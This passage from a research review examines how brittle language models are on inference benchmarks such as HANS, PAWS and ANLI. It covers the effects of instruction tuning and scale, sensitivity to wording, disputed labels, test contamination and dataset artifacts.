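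Neither change raised scores on PAWS much, and all four models scored below 50%. Tu and colleagues suggest that QQP has too few exceptions for such a difficult pattern. When they trained the models directly on 11,990 examples from each test, the models soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and unlike HANS sentences, they do not come from a handful of templates.

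This account may also apply to prompted models, which are not fine-tuned on MNLI. Ordinary text contains many sentences that use the same words in a different order to mean different things, and a larger corpus contains more of them. That would fit code-davinci-002's much better score on PAWS. But Tu and colleagues removed exceptions only from fine-tuning data, so applying the account to pretraining is still a guess.

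They also found that training a model on several related datasets at once improved its accuracy on the hard tests, mainly because the model learned more from the exceptions. Instruction tuning applies the same idea to dozens of datasets.

### FLAN, T0 and Adversarial NLI

Wei, Bosma and colleagues built FLAN, one of the first instruction-tuned models, at Google (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, 2021). They started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion weights, and collected 62 public datasets covering twelve kinds of task. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that described the task in ordinary language. To test FLAN on NLI, they tuned a version without NLI data or paraphrase data, which they considered too similar to NLI.

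With no solved examples in its prompt, FLAN outscored GPT-3 on ANLI by a large margin, even when GPT-3 had examples. FLAN's instruction tuning took less than 2% as many training steps as its pretraining.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of tuning at a much smaller size. Its model, T0, came from the BigScience research project and was built on a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion weights, a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. T0 outscored GPT-3 on every NLI dataset when neither was given solved examples, although it too had trained on no NLI data. The untuned T5 model, given the same prompts, did not have this lead. FLAN did better than T0 on ANLI, but T0++, a version tuned on more datasets, matched FLAN with less than a tenth as many weights.

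Tuning can thus raise ANLI scores without adding weights or NLI examples. But GPT-3 scored close to chance on ANLI, so beating it was not difficult. T0's training also included paraphrase questions such as those in QQP, the kind of data Wei and colleagues had excluded.

Wei and colleagues also came close to testing every combination of size and tuning. They tested models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion weights, with and without tuning, on three kinds of task left out of the tuning data. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models and made the three smaller ones worse. Learning some 40 tuning tasks may have used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

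Sanh and colleagues, by contrast, found that tuning improved even small T5 models, with 11 billion and 3 billion weights. They suggest two reasons. T5 first learned by filling in blanks, which often works better than next-word prediction before fine-tuning, and their prompts were more varied. One prompt, for example, cast the model as a Quora administrator deciding whether to merge two questions. The size at which tuning starts to help therefore depends on the base model and the tuning data.

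The table shows how much of the full comparison each experiment covers.

| Experiment | Sizes | Tuned and untuned versions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues (BERT, RoBERTa) | 2 | Fine-tuned on one task only | Standard and altered |
| Madaan and colleagues (Llama 3.1) | 3 | Untuned only | ANLI and easier NLI tests |
| Mueller and colleagues (PaLM) | 1 | Both | HANS, without a standard test |
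| Wei and colleagues (LaMDA-PT) | 5 | Both | Average over many tests, including ANLI |
| Sanh and colleagues (T5) | 2 | Both | Many tests, including ANLI |

Only the LaMDA-PT and T5 studies vary both model size and instruction tuning, and neither measures a brittleness gap. The LaMDA-PT study averages ANLI scores with scores on SNLI and other ordinary tests, so a higher average could come from the ordinary tests alone.

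### Learning the format or resisting the shortcut

Instruction tuning might raise a model's ANLI score by making it better at comparing the two texts, or only by teaching it the expected answer format. Several results suggest that learning the format accounts for much of the gain.

Wei and colleagues explain that an untuned model may split its probability among many ways of saying "yes", so the exact word "yes" can be less likely than "no" even when positive answers are more likely overall. To address this, they listed the permitted answers at the end of each FLAN prompt. They tested the untuned model, LaMDA-PT, with the prompts OpenAI had written for GPT-3, because it did not handle instructions well. Some of FLAN's advantage could therefore come from its prompts.

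Instruction tuning helped much less when the format was already familiar to the model. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, many of which ask the model to finish a sentence, FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three. T0 had trouble with HellaSwag, which also asks the model to finish a passage, but its median accuracy rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and let the model complete the text.

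Madaan and colleagues got a sharp gain on ANLI by adding a single solved example to the prompt, which also suggests that instruction tuning helped, since an instruction-tuned model has already been trained on thousands of such examples.

Format cannot explain all the gains, however. Sanh and colleagues gave T0 and its base model the same prompts and took the most probable permitted answer as the response, so the base model could not fail by writing something else. It could still have preferred one label regardless of the question, as Megatron-Turing did on HANS. Wei and colleagues also tuned models on FLAN's training tasks with the instructions removed or replaced by the dataset's name. Both versions did much worse than FLAN on tasks they had not seen, so practice on many tasks was not enough without the instructions.

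HANS separates the two effects better, because a shortcut lowers accuracy only on the non-entailment items. Instruction tuning made PaLM accept more of the invalid hypotheses, while text-davinci-002 rejected more hypotheses, both valid and invalid, than code-davinci-002. In both cases average accuracy over the two labels fell, so the tuned models favored a different label but were no better at telling valid hypotheses from invalid ones.

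The tuning data may explain Flan-PaLM's result. The FLAN collection includes NLI datasets, which Wei and colleagues removed only to test NLI, and a developer who wants a useful model has no reason to leave them out. If Flan-PaLM's tuning data included MNLI, it included the same lopsided examples that taught BERT to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Flan-PaLM accepted 97% of the false hypotheses that copied a complete clause from the premise, as a model using that shortcut would. Confirming this explanation would require tuning PaLM with and without the NLI data.

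ANLI scores are also harder to interpret when a model's tuning data includes NLI examples. Training on ANLI's own pairs made RoBERTa better at ANLI but not at questions with misleading word overlap. A tuned model that scores well on ANLI may have learned how ANLI's writers phrased things, and outsiders cannot check this when companies do not publish their tuning data.

### Instructions the model has not seen

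Instruction tuning is meant to make a model follow a request however someone words it. Sanh and colleagues tested this by varying the number of training prompts per dataset. Training on one prompt per dataset raised accuracy on unseen tasks but did not reliably reduce the differences in accuracy between test prompts. Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised median accuracy on 8 of 11 datasets and narrowed the spread across test prompts on 7. Adding prompts that reversed the task, such as asking for a question that fits an answer, raised the median on 9 and narrowed the spread on 8.

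Adding training datasets did not have the same effect as adding prompts. Going from 39 to 49 datasets raised the median on all five test datasets but narrowed the spread on only one. On ANLI, some prompts always did badly, so the spread widened as the others improved. This suggests that a model learns to handle different wordings by training on them, and that adding tasks helps much less. However, Wei and colleagues found that extra templates made almost no difference to FLAN. Sanh and colleagues suspect that FLAN's templates were too similar to one another.

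The T0 paper also tested GPT-3 on RTE, the older inference test, with the ten prompts used for T0. OpenAI's published prompt scored 58.8%, below the 63.5% OpenAI had reported. The other nine had a median of 53.0%, close to chance. The paper took this as a sign that T0 might be more robust to wording than GPT-3. But those nine prompts scored within a point or two of one another, so GPT-3 was consistent only in doing poorly with nearly all the prompts.

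Tuned models still do worse when the wording is unfamiliar. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) collected instructions for 75 tasks from 36 graduate students in language processing. It tested Flan models, T0 and Alpaca (a chat model built on Llama) with wordings from their tuning data and with new ones that asked for the same thing. The new wordings consistently lowered performance. Adding a training penalty for answering differently when the wording changed recovered a modest part of the lost performance.

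Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried a similar remedy in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*. They trained Alpaca to give similar hidden states to two wordings of the same request, and different hidden states to requests that shared an instruction but had different questions and answers. They then tested it on GLUE tasks it had trained on, using new instructions altered by typos, replaced words, random additions or paraphrasing. The method raised average accuracy by 2.5 points over ordinary tuning on the same data. Since the tasks were familiar, the remaining errors are probably due to wording.

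These experiments show that a weakness remains after tuning, but not that tuning causes it, since a base model may handle unfamiliar instructions even worse. The grammar tasks of Mueller and colleagues give a stronger sign that further training can do harm. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, did at least as well as the other GPT-3.5 models when the test sentences fitted the pattern in the prompt, but consistently worse when only the true grammatical rule gave the right answer. Mueller and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback favors answers that sound right to people over attention to sentence structure. They call the finding preliminary because it rests on one model whose training OpenAI has not fully described.

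### Are larger, tuned models less reliable?

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is a wide-ranging criticism of both changes. It compares several model families as their developers made them larger and trained them to follow instructions. It examines whether models find the same questions easy as people do, whether they avoid questions they cannot answer, and whether rewording a question changes the answer.

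Questions that people found easy were also easier for the models. But the larger, tuned models still made mistakes on easy questions, so users could not rely on them without checking at any level of difficulty. These models also avoided fewer questions than earlier models and more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible. They were more stable when questions were reworded, although some instability remained at every level of difficulty.

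The models got better at handling rewording, the measure closest to brittleness, so "less reliable" does not mean that they became more brittle. A model that avoids fewer questions can also give more correct answers and more wrong ones. Suppose an older model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 50 right, while a newer one answers all 100 and gets 75 right. The newer model is more accurate over all 100 questions, but its wrong answers have risen from 10 to 25, and it will more often mislead a user who assumes that it only answers when it knows. Whether that counts as a decline depends on how much harm a mistake does.

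Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and data at the Open University of Catalonia, told Science Media Centre Spain that the study was interesting and well made. He summarised its finding as better performance on hard tasks and lower reliability on simple ones. Schellaert went further in the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. He argued that human supervision cannot correct the errors, because people trust the models too much, and that general-purpose AI needs a fundamental change in design.

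To cover some of the newer models released before the study came out, Zhou and colleagues published dozens of examples in which OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B failed in the same ways. They describe these examples as anecdotal. The examples show that the problem still exists but not how common it is, so they cannot show whether these models were more or less reliable than earlier ones.

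### Where size did not help

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers from two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and found that the larger models were harder to mislead with deliberately altered text on some tasks but not on others. When they added altered examples to the training data, the larger models learned more from each example, so size seems to help more reliably when the training addresses the weakness.

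On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones even on ordinary questions. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find such tasks. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), entrants submitted text-completion questions with plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on them. One of the prize tasks was NeQA, the set of negated multiple-choice questions. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that, in analyses of the prize tasks, larger models could use their extra capacity for unhelpful shortcuts, such as copying an undesirable pattern or relying on a misleading signal.

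*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on 6 of the 11 prize tasks, accuracy fell with model size at first but rose again in still larger models. This could happen if small models are too weak to detect the misleading pattern, medium-sized ones follow it and the largest ignore it. With one solved example in the prompt, none of the 11 tasks still showed a steady decline, and adding worked reasoning turned many U-shaped trends into steady improvement. However, someone had to write those examples for each task, and a user who doesn't know which misleading pattern a question contains cannot do so.

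Later results on negation partly fit the same pattern. The larger of the two small Llama models did much better on NeQA, but in Yoon and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna kept its original answer more often than the largest Gemma 3 model did when "not" was added.

Reasoning models add another kind of scale, the amount of text a model writes before it answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* presents tasks on which accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer. These tasks were designed to show the effect, so they are evidence that it exists but not that it is common. NoisyBench wasn't designed to show the effect, but it showed a similar pattern on questions with misleading passages.

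## How much of the remaining error comes from the tests?

Disputed labels can lower a model's score, as can a test whose builders kept only questions that fooled certain models. Scores can also be too high if the model saw the test in training or if the questions give away their answers. On MNLI, disputed labels probably explain a good share of the best 2024 base models' errors. On ANLI, wrong or debatable labels seem to affect only about 6% of the questions, far too few to explain why the same models scored below 70% on its hardest round.

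### A hundred labels per question

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI questions. They deliberately chose disputed questions, on which only three of the five original labels agreed. Workers had to pass a short qualifying test, and about one question in ten was a check with a clear answer. The team blocked anyone who scored below 75% on the checks, so carelessness explains little of the remaining disagreement.

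On some questions, people split evenly. One premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. On other questions, most people disagreed with the official label. One premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label is entailment, but 93 of the 100 people chose neutral.

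The new majority differed from the official label on 25% of the SNLI questions and 32% of the MNLI questions. If all the other labels in the two development sets are right, these disagreements amount to 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets. A model that always gave the majority's answer would therefore score only about 95% on MNLI.

To estimate how well people would do, the team collected another 100 labels per question from new workers, for 200 questions from each part, and scored the second group's majority answer as if it were a model's. The table compares the result with those of RoBERTa-large, which the team had fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI, and the largest Llama 3.1, which Madaan and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning.

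| Answers from | SNLI part, original labels | SNLI part, new majority | MNLI part, original labels | MNLI part, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second group of 100 people | 77.5% | 94% | 66% | 86% |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9% | 78.7% | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 64.6% | 67.3% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Always the most common label | 44.7% | 53.7% | 45.1% | 46.3% |

RoBERTa did as well as a hundred people when judged by the original MNLI labels, but was more than 22 points behind them when judged by the new majority labels. Poor labels can therefore hide a model's errors as well as make correct answers look wrong. RoBERTa may have learned the habits of the original labelers from its training data, which would raise its score only when it is judged by their labels.

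Accuracy also depended on how much people agreed on the answer. The 2020 models scored about 90% on the questions with the most agreement and about 50% on those with the least.

### Forty predictions of Llama 3.1

Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI predictions of the largest Llama model, mainly ones counted as errors, and found some room for interpretation in every case. One premise reads "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is contradiction. The model answered "neutral", and 31 of 100 people agreed.

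In another case, the premise is that the speaker had thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's. The hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign the best. The model and 66 of 100 people answered "entailment", but the official label is "neutral", so the model's answer counted as wrong.

"Some room for interpretation" is a lenient standard, and Madaan and colleagues found the same ambiguity in some predictions that counted as correct. All the examples they print come from ChaosNLI, whose questions were chosen because people disagreed about them. If the rest of the 40 came from ChaosNLI too, they were almost certain to find ambiguity.

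The table gives a firmer estimate. On the disputed MNLI questions, the model got 36% wrong by the original labels and 30% wrong by the new majority. The second group of people got 14% wrong by the new majority. So about 6 of the 36 points come from labels that most people reject, about 14 come from questions on which even two large groups can differ, and the other 16 seem to be the model's own errors. This division is rough, because the human figure rests on 200 questions and the model may not fail on the same questions as people.

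The disputed questions make up about 16% of the MNLI development set, and the model's errors on them lower its overall accuracy by about 6 points. If its full MNLI score is in the 80 to 90% range that Madaan and colleagues report for the best models on the easier tests, disputed questions account for about 30 to 60% of its MNLI errors.

Disagreement between annotators can also come from mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these from valid differences in interpretation. Annotators relabeled 500 MNLI questions and explained each label, then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense. A label counts as an error if no sound explanation supports it, however many people chose it. GPT-4 was the best automatic system at finding these errors, but it did worse than people.

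### Reasoning models on disputed questions

A long chain of thought helps little when several answers are defensible. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) tested seven open reasoning models, with 20 to 70 billion weights, on ChaosNLI and recorded each model's answers before and after it reasoned. On the SNLI questions, all seven improved, from a range of 55–77% to 75–78%. On the MNLI questions, five got worse, and the final scores ranged from 61 to 69%. RoBERTa-large had reached about the same scores in 2020.

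Chen and colleagues then gave each model the chains of thought that the others had written. On MNLI, the text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, so a model nearly always accepted the conclusion it read. But the text accounted for only 9% of the variation in how closely the model's probabilities matched the spread of human labels, while which model read it accounted for 83%. The reasoning ends in one label and gives little information about how many people would choose another.

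In most cases, the models' probabilities moved closer to the spread of human answers after reasoning, even when accuracy fell. Madaan and colleagues found that larger Llama and Mistral models matched that spread better than smaller ones, although two groups of people still resembled each other much more closely than the models resembled people. Nie, Zhou and Bansal found no such benefit from size in 2020.

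### Label errors in Adversarial NLI

ChaosNLI does not cover ANLI, and no human score on the finished ANLI test is available as a ceiling. The closest evidence comes from a linguist who annotated all 3,200 development questions for Williams and colleagues. She disagreed with the official label on about 3% of them and thought another 3% or so could reasonably have more than one label. Nie and colleagues had found quality problems in 3 to 4% of a smaller sample.

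Some labels depend on the date. In one passage, *Henry V* is a 2012 television film, and the hypothesis is that it "is 7 years old this year". Whether that is false or uncertain depends on when someone reads it. The horror film that was "both 41 years old and 15 years old" in 2019 has a similar problem. In 2026 the two versions are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that answers "contradiction" based on the current year is correct but marked wrong.

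If the linguist's judgments are right, a perfect reader would score roughly 94 to 97%. In round 3, individual checkers matched the writer's label 84% of the time, which gives a lower estimate. That figure is probably too low, because checkers can misjudge valid questions and because the builders later dropped questions on which nobody agreed. The best base models of 2024 scored below 70% on round 3, so even by the lower estimate, at least 14 points of their error come from something other than the labels.

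### Questions chosen because a model failed

ANLI's test sets contain only confirmed model errors, so they exaggerate the weakness of the models that made those errors. In round 3, the writers were trying to fool RoBERTa, but it gave the label they intended on about 83% of their attempts, compared with 20.4% of the test set.

Selection also distorts comparisons between models. When trained on the same SNLI and MNLI data, RoBERTa scored about four points higher than BERT on MNLI. But on the questions written to fool RoBERTa, BERT scored higher, 28.9% to 25.4% in round 2 and 28.8% to 22.1% in round 3. Judged by these scores alone, BERT might seem more robust.

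Nie and colleagues answered that several copies of RoBERTa had failed, not just one network. But the copies shared a design and training data, so their failures show a weakness of RoBERTa, not necessarily of language models in general. Nie and colleagues also argued that future rounds could set writers against a more varied group of models, which would improve new tests but not the existing one.

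Later evidence supports both sides. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models, one at a time, to filter easy questions out of existing tests. Filtering with a stronger model left questions that were harder for every model. In smaller experiments on ANLI and a similar question-answering test, scores again fell across models, but they fell most for the model used to collect the questions.

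The objection is therefore strong for BERT and RoBERTa and weak for later models. Nobody used GPT-3 or Llama to choose ANLI's questions, so the selection gives no obvious reason to distrust a comparison between them. But GPT-4's results on AdvGLUE++ show that a model with a high score may still be vulnerable to attacks aimed at models more similar to it.

### Test questions in the training data

SNLI has been public since 2015, and ANLI and HANS since 2019, so any of them may be in a newer model's training text. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and searched the training data for text from these test sets. They gave each test question a contamination score, which is the share of its tokens that lie in a run of eight consecutive tokens also found in the training data.

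They then chose a threshold, treated every question above it as contaminated, and calculated

estimated gain = accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the clean questions

If a model scored 80% on the whole test and 70% on the clean questions, its estimated gain from leaked questions would be 10 points. The estimate was repeated at many thresholds because no single one clearly separates a leaked question from a common phrase.

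The estimated gain was close to zero for both models. HANS had almost no overlap with the training text. Large parts of SNLI and MNLI overlapped with it at low thresholds, probably because their premises came from public sources, but this did not affect accuracy. For ANLI, the gain jumped at the lowest threshold, where almost every question counted as contaminated. Madaan and colleagues dismissed this jump because very few clean questions remained and the estimate changed erratically as they added more.

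This is reassuring about the 70-billion-weight model, but less so about the smaller one, which never rose above chance on SNLI, MNLI or HANS and so had no gains that contamination could have caused.

The method also misses reworded copies. Changing one word in every seven breaks all the eight-token runs, yet a model could still learn the answer from the altered text. The method would likewise miss a translation or summary that states the label. An overlapping passage may be harmless if the training text lacks the hypothesis and the label, but the score does not distinguish harmless overlap from harmful overlap.

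Outsiders also cannot apply the method to GPT-5 or Claude, because it requires the full training text, which their developers do not publish. The result does not cover the instruction-tuned versions of open models either, because tuning collections such as FLAN's include NLI datasets.

### Sentences with the nouns removed

A model can also score well on a test it hasn't seen if the questions contain enough clues to the answers. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) measured this in *NLI Data Sanity Check*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on ordinary MNLI data and RoBERTa-large on a collection that included ANLI, then tested both on sentences with all the nouns or all the verbs removed.

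| Test | Model | Intact | No nouns | No verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | BERT-base | 83.7% | 69.8% | 74.0% |
| ANLI round 1 | RoBERTa-large | 73.8% | 43.7% | 54.6% |
| ANLI round 2 | RoBERTa-large | 48.9% | 36.0% | 44.7% |
| ANLI round 3 | RoBERTa-large | 44.4% | 32.4% | 39.3% |

With all nouns removed from the MNLI sentences, BERT kept about 70% of its advantage over always choosing the most common label. It correctly labeled the pair "The intends that with appropriate in developing this" and "The discourages to consult with any" as a contradiction. Talman and colleagues concluded that BERT was relying on leftover clues instead of meaning.

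That is probably true of many pairs, but not all. Another pair that BERT got right begins "To be sure, not all are" and continues with "Every single is a". A person could also guess that these contradict each other, because "not all" conflicts with "every single". The experiment shows that much of MNLI can be answered without knowing what the sentences are about, but not that every such answer relies on a trick.

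RoBERTa lost 30 points on round 1 of ANLI, which suggests that the test depends more on the content of the sentences. The smaller losses on rounds 2 and 3 are weaker evidence, because RoBERTa started not far above chance and fell close to it. Shuffling the words of ANLI sentences also reduced RoBERTa's accuracy to 34–36% on every round, whereas earlier work had found that BERT models often still performed well on GLUE tasks after shuffling.

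However, ANLI does contain some clues. When Talman and colleagues removed the nouns from the training data, RoBERTa still scored 41.0% on intact round 3 questions. That was just 3.4 points lower than after normal training and close to the 42.8% it scored when it saw only the hypotheses.

These results mean that the brittleness gaps of 2019 and 2020 came partly from inflated MNLI scores. Fine-tuned models earned some of their MNLI points from clues, which widened the gap between those scores and their scores on harder tests. Talman and colleagues did not test prompted models, which may depend less on such clues.

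### Which tests can still measure brittleness?

Overall accuracy on SNLI and MNLI is now a poor way to rank strong models, because small differences may come from questions on which people disagree. Researchers could compare models only on questions with high agreement, but even models from 2020 got about 90% of those right. The two tests are more useful as the easy half of a comparison, if the model has not been tuned on them.

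Label errors in ANLI begin to matter at scores in the mid-90s, so it can still separate models that score well below that. It works for comparing models that weren't used to build it, but not for comparing BERT with RoBERTa. AdvGLUE is less useful for newer models because most of its altered sentences had to fool BERT and RoBERTa to be included.

HANS has held up better. Its labels follow from grammar, and no model's mistakes determined which questions were included. Its two-label format also avoids disputes like the one about Cuba. The templates have been public since 2019, so new ones would be safer for testing current models.

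Bad labels have the least effect on tests that ask the same question twice, the second time with a typo, a new format or a reworded request. A wrong label applies to both versions, so it cannot by itself create a gap between them. Contrast sets are more exposed because the edit usually changes the answer, and someone has to label the new version correctly. Even a repeated question can mislead if its answer is disputed, since a model that is almost evenly divided between two labels may switch after a trivial change. Collecting many human labels for the questions on which models switch would show how often disputed answers are involved.
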